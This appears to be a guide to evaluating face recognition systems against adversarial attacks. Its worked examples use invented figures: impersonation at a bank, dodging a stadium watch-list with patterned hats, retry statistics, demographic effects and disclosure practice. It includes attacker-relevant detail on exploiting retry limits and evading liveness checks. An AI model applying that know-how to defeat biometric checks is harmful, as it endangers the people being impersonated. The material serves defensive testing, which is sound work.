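The attacker has somebody else's passport and wants to pass as its owner. To test this attack, 300 volunteers each wear an accessory designed to make the system match them to a different victim, and 1,000 genuine customers go through the same check. The results are invented.

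| What the bank measures | Result | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers accepted on the first try | 6 of 300 (2.0%) | 0.7–4.3% |
| Attackers accepted within five tries | 15 of 300 (5.0%) | 2.8–8.1% |
| The same volunteers without the accessory, within five tries | 0 of 300 | at most 1.0% |
| Genuine customers rejected on the first try | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 0.3–1.6% |
| Genuine customers rejected after five tries | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) | 0.02–0.7% |

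The bank accepts attackers on the first try at about 200 times the FMR. If the five tries were independent, a 2% success rate per try would give 9.6% overall. The overall rate here is only 5% because an accessory that fails once often fails again for the same reason. The test therefore needs to include retries, since a calculation from single tries can be wrong.

The rejection rate for genuine customers also needs a closer look. The 0.8% on the first try seems to satisfy NIST's limit of one in 100 for FNMR, but the true rate could be as high as 1.6%. (Some of these rejections may also come from the liveness check, which FNMR doesn't include.)

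The number of tries matters even more for signing in. After five consecutive failures, NIST requires a delay of at least 30 seconds before each new try, and after 50 the system must switch off face recognition. These limits rise to 10 and 100 if the system has presentation attack detection that meets NIST's requirements. The next table shows the chance that at least one try succeeds, assuming the tries are independent.

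| Tries | Ordinary impostor, 0.01% per try | Attacker, 1% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 63% |

An attack that works only once in a hundred tries can therefore be a serious problem even if the attacker stays within the permitted limits. The extra tries make sense if the detection stops most attacks, but they help an attacker whose accessory gets past it. NIST's limits are maximums, so an operator can set lower ones.

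A retry limit on each account doesn't stop an attacker from moving on to the next one. With 1,000 stolen passports and a 5% success rate per passport, an attacker would open about 50 accounts. The bank should report whether it also limits attempts by device or network address.

### A watch-list

A stadium, by contrast, searches 20,000 visitors a day against a gallery of banned people, and a guard checks every alert. A banned person wants to avoid being matched, and almost none of the other visitors are enrolled.

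To see how gallery size affects the results, take the bell-curve scores used earlier for *RobFR*, in which two photographs of the same person score 0.65 on average. Suppose a plain hat lowers a banned visitor's average score to 0.57, and a hat with an adversarial pattern lowers it to 0.45. The operator wants about 20 false alerts a day, which is an FPIR of one in 1,000.

| | 500 enrolled | 5,000 enrolled | 50,000 enrolled |
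|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts a day if the threshold stays at 0.343 | 20 | 199 | 1,903 |
| Threshold that keeps false alerts at 20 a day | 0.343 | 0.375 | 0.404 |
| Banned visitors missed at that threshold, no hat | 2.0% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Missed with a plain hat | 6.5% | 9.7% | 13% |
| Missed with the patterned hat | 24% | 31% | 38% |

These figures assume that all comparisons are independent, so a real test would have to run the searches. But they show why one dodging rate isn't enough, since the rate rises with gallery size when the stadium adjusts the threshold to limit false alerts.

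With 500 people enrolled, the system misses 24% of visitors in patterned hats, but it would miss 6.5% in any hat. The pattern therefore accounts for only about 17 percentage points of the misses.

The test should count false alerts from ordinary visitors separately from those that people cause on purpose. Accomplices whose altered faces match someone on the list could keep the guard busy while a banned visitor walks in. The test should also record how often each ordinary visitor causes a false alert, since a daily average would hide a person whom the guards stop repeatedly.

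The guard can correct a false alert but not a miss, because a visitor whose match score is below the threshold never appears on the screen. Human review therefore doesn't reduce the dodging rate in this design. If a police search instead shows a list of candidates without a threshold, the report should give the rank of the right person and the number of candidates the investigator looked at.

A test of the guard has to reproduce what the guard sees. A close crop of the face may leave out a patterned hat that the full picture would show. Testers should report whether the screen gives the similarity score, how many candidates it shows and how old the enrolled photographs are. With 20 false alerts a day and one real one a month, a guard dismisses about 600 false alerts for every real one. Testers can add known matches at unpredictable times to find out whether the guard still notices them. A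 guard tested on 20 carefully prepared pairs in a quiet room would probably do better than one working at the stadium.

NIST requires manual review before a provider rejects an application because of a 1:N match. It also requires training and yearly assessment for staff who compare faces, including realistic cases such as twins, relatives and other people who look alike. These rules apply to identity services, but a watch-list operator could use the same kind of assessment.

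### How many attempts are enough?

An attack that fails 300 times out of 300 may still have a true success rate above zero. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

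The same arithmetic probably explains some of the numbers in the FIDO rules. The lower level of certification for remote face checks requires a false accept rate below 1% and 25 people, who form 300 different pairs. The higher level requires 100 people, who form 4,950 pairs. If none of these pairs matched, the 95% bound would be about one in 1,650, but the FIDO Alliance uses 80% confidence and a smaller factor of 1.51. This gives a bound of about one in 3,300, just inside the higher level's limit of one in 3,000.

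But 300 pairs made from 25 people aren't independent, because each person appears in 24 of them. One person whose face matches many others can cause up to 24 errors.

Repeated attempts by the same people are a bigger problem in attack tests, where volunteers are expensive and photographs are cheap. Suppose ten people each provide 30 altered images and all 300 fail. How much these images tell us depends on how similar the results for one person tend to be. A common formula for the effective number of attempts is

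n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the total number of images, m is the number per person, and r is the correlation between results for the same person.

| Correlation within a person | Effective attempts out of 300 | 95% upper bound if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

When every attempt fails, the data contain no information about r, so the tester can't show that it is small. The cautious choice is to count the ten people, not the 300 images, and report a bound of 26%. Testing 300 people with one image each would be far more informative than testing ten people with 30 each.

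When some attempts succeed, the tester can estimate the uncertainty by resampling people. A computer draws people at random from the test group, with repeats allowed, keeps all the results for each person drawn, and recalculates the success rate. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of these rates gives an approximate confidence range. Resampling single images would make the range too narrow. In an impersonation test, the tester has to resample the victims too, because results from 300 attackers who all target the same person mainly show how easily that person can be impersonated.

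### People and groups that an average hides

An average impersonation rate of 5% could mean that every victim faces a 5% risk, or that the attack always works on one person in 20 and never on anyone else. The second case may be worse for a bank, since an attacker who finds out which customers are vulnerable can target only them. The test report should therefore show how the success rate varies between victims as well as the average.

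Some people can look especially vulnerable by chance alone. If 100 victims each face ten independent attempts with a true success rate of 5%, about one of them will be successfully imitated three or more times. To find out whether that person really is easy to imitate, the tester has to attack them again with new images.

The same applies to genuine users. A first-try rejection rate of 1% is a minor annoyance if every user has the same 1% chance of rejection on each try, because almost nobody would fail five tries in a row. But if the system rejects one person in 100 every time, retries don't help that person. The bank needs another way to check their identity, and testers need to count the people who never get through.

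Accuracy on ordinary photographs also varies between demographic groups. NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images of over eight million people and reported in 2019 that most of the algorithms showed such differences. Its current identity guidelines allow the error rate for any group to be at most 25% higher than the rate for the whole population. A system with an overall FMR of one in 10,000 could therefore have an FMR of up to 1.25 in 10,000 for one group.

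Checking that limit takes a lot of data. A tester needs to see around 64 errors to measure an error rate to within about 25% of its value. For each group, that means about 640,000 independent comparisons at an FMR of one in 10,000, and about 11,000 genuine attempts, ideally by different people, at NIST's example FNMR of 0.6%.

There is little direct evidence on how attacks affect different demographic groups. The closest evidence here comes from Bhatta and colleagues, who also tested their check on top-ranked matches using probes degraded by blur, low resolution and simulated air turbulence, and photographs of people in sunglasses. The check's accuracy differed only slightly between groups and was a little lower for women in some conditions. But none of these changes was designed to cause an error, so an attack could still affect the groups unequally.

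A difference in FMR between groups might also affect how easily an attacker can impersonate their members. With the same bell curves for scores between different people, a threshold of 0.280 gives an FMR of one in 10,000. Suppose a second group has an FMR ten times as high because its members score 0.044 higher against one another on average. An average impersonator has to turn the embedding by 15.1° to reach the threshold in the first group and by 12.6° in the second. The tenfold increase in FMR therefore reduces the required turn by only about a sixth.

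The difference in attack success between the groups depends on the attack's strength. Suppose an attack raises both groups' average scores by the same amount, bringing the first group's to 0.250, without changing the spread of scores. It succeeds 33% of the time in the first group and 58% in the second. A much weaker attack would almost always fail in both groups, and a much stronger one would almost always succeed. A tester who uses a single perturbation budget could therefore miss the difference. Reporting the smallest successful perturbation for each group avoids this.

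The network may also respond more strongly to small pixel changes in some faces than in others, perhaps because its training data included fewer similar faces. FMR and FNMR on ordinary photographs don't measure this, so equal error rates don't guarantee equal resistance to attack. To compare groups fairly, testers should pair attackers with victims from the same group, since a real impostor would probably choose a victim that way, and use the operator's single threshold for everyone.

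### Test the parts or the whole system?

Testing the face network alone takes little effort, and a tester can run thousands of altered images through it, repeat the test exactly and find out which change caused a failure. The result may still be misleading, because in the deployed system the network never receives an image that the face detector or liveness check rejects. It also doesn't receive the crop that the tester prepared if the real detector produces a different one, as happened with the faces on T-shirts.

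Testing the whole system includes all these steps and measures the outcome that matters to the operator. But it needs real people and takes much longer, so the samples are usually small. A good overall result may also hide a weak component if a strong one compensates for it.

A combined result for the bank's test can hide how often attackers fool the face network. Suppose that, on the first try, the liveness check stopped 240 of the 300 attackers, the face network rejected another 54, and six got through. The attackers' success rate is 2% for the whole system, but 10% among the 60 who reached the network.

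Suppose the bank saved the 240 images that the liveness check had stopped, ran them through the network afterwards, and found that 90 matched the victim. The network would then have accepted 96 of all 300 images, or 32%. If someone later finds a way to inject images without triggering the liveness check, the bank's risk could rise from 2% to 32%, which the bank could not have predicted from the overall result or the 10% alone.

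Multiplying the separate rates would mislead the bank, as it would with the detectors discussed earlier. The result, 20% of 32%, is 6.4%, over three times the true rate of 2%. In this example, the images that matched best were also the most likely to look fake. An adaptive attacker would look for images without that weakness and might succeed more than 2% of the time.

Testers can sensibly use large tests of the network to find strong attacks, then try the best ones on the complete system. They should save the image at each stage of the complete test so that they can later find which step stopped an attack. CEN/TS 18099 takes a similar approach to injection, with separate measures for the detection component and the full system.

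Even a test of the full biometric system can miss weaknesses in the parts around it. ISO/IEC 19792, the ISO standard for evaluating the security of biometric systems, covers recognition performance, presentation attack detection and privacy, but leaves out requirements for databases and communication channels (ISO, 2025). An attacker who can replace a template in the bank's database doesn't need an adversarial example, so the operator has to test the database and communication channels as well.

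### When to test again

Zhang and Sun point out that face recognition systems go through many versions and that developers have to re-evaluate robustness for each one. How much of the test they have to repeat depends on what changed.

| What changed | What to run again | What the tester can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Face network | all attacks, after making new templates | original photographs and the test plan |
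| Threshold | attacks that stop once they reach it | saved scores |
| Gallery | searches, at the new size | saved probe embeddings |
| Camera, face detector or liveness check | tests of the whole system with real people | network results on the same aligned crops |

A new network usually arranges its embeddings differently, so the operator can't compare new probes with old templates. Saved attack images can quickly reveal obvious problems, but, as with TALFW, testers also need new attacks, computed on the new network.

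The tester can use saved scores to evaluate a new threshold on ordinary photographs, but not on attacks that stopped as soon as they crossed the old threshold. If the operator raises the threshold from 0.35 to 0.40, an attack that stopped at 0.351 now fails, even though the attacker could have reached 0.401 with a little more effort.

A test can become out of date as the gallery grows, even if the software stays the same. Under NIST's 90% rule, a test with 9,000 enrolled people remains valid until the real gallery passes 10,000. Bhatta and colleagues also warn that a fixed threshold becomes less suitable as enrolment grows and the data change. It also matters who is added, because some faces match others far more easily than most do.

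It helps to test two versions of a system on the same pairs of attackers and victims. Suppose attacks fool the old version for 30 of 300 pairs and the new version for 42. If these were separate samples, the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13). But suppose a pair-by-pair comparison shows that 24 pairs fooled both versions, six fooled only the old one and 18 fooled only the new one. If the two versions were equally robust, a split at least as uneven as 18 to six would occur only about 2% of the time. The paired comparison therefore gives much stronger evidence that the update made the system weaker, without requiring more volunteers.

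The operator should also repeat the adaptive part of the test periodically, even if the system hasn't changed, because attackers can use methods developed since the last test. NIST requires periodic testing of recognition and attack detection by independent organisations, but its biometric requirements don't specify an interval.

### Consent and disclosure

An attack test uses the faces of both attackers and victims, and both groups need to consent. A victim's consent should cover the creation of images that match their template, because someone could use such an image to impersonate them after the test. NIST requires explicit consent from applicants whose biometric data a service collects, and participation in its performance tests has to be voluntary. For software-only systems, the FIDO Alliance forbids suppliers from keeping the test images for later use.

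Testers can reduce the risk by making separate templates for the test and deleting them afterwards. They should store working attack images as carefully as passwords. Unlike a leaked password, which the victim can change, a leaked image will keep matching the victim's face for as long as the operator uses the same network.

If an attack works, the operator and the supplier need to know before the public does. The operator can often reduce the danger within a day by allowing fewer tries or adding a manual check, while a new network may take months. The private report should contain enough detail for the supplier to repeat the attack. The public report can leave out the working images and patterns, but it should give the system version, threshold, gallery size, number of people, attack success rates and errors on ordinary faces. NIST already requires identity services to publish their biometric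 test results, at least in summary form.
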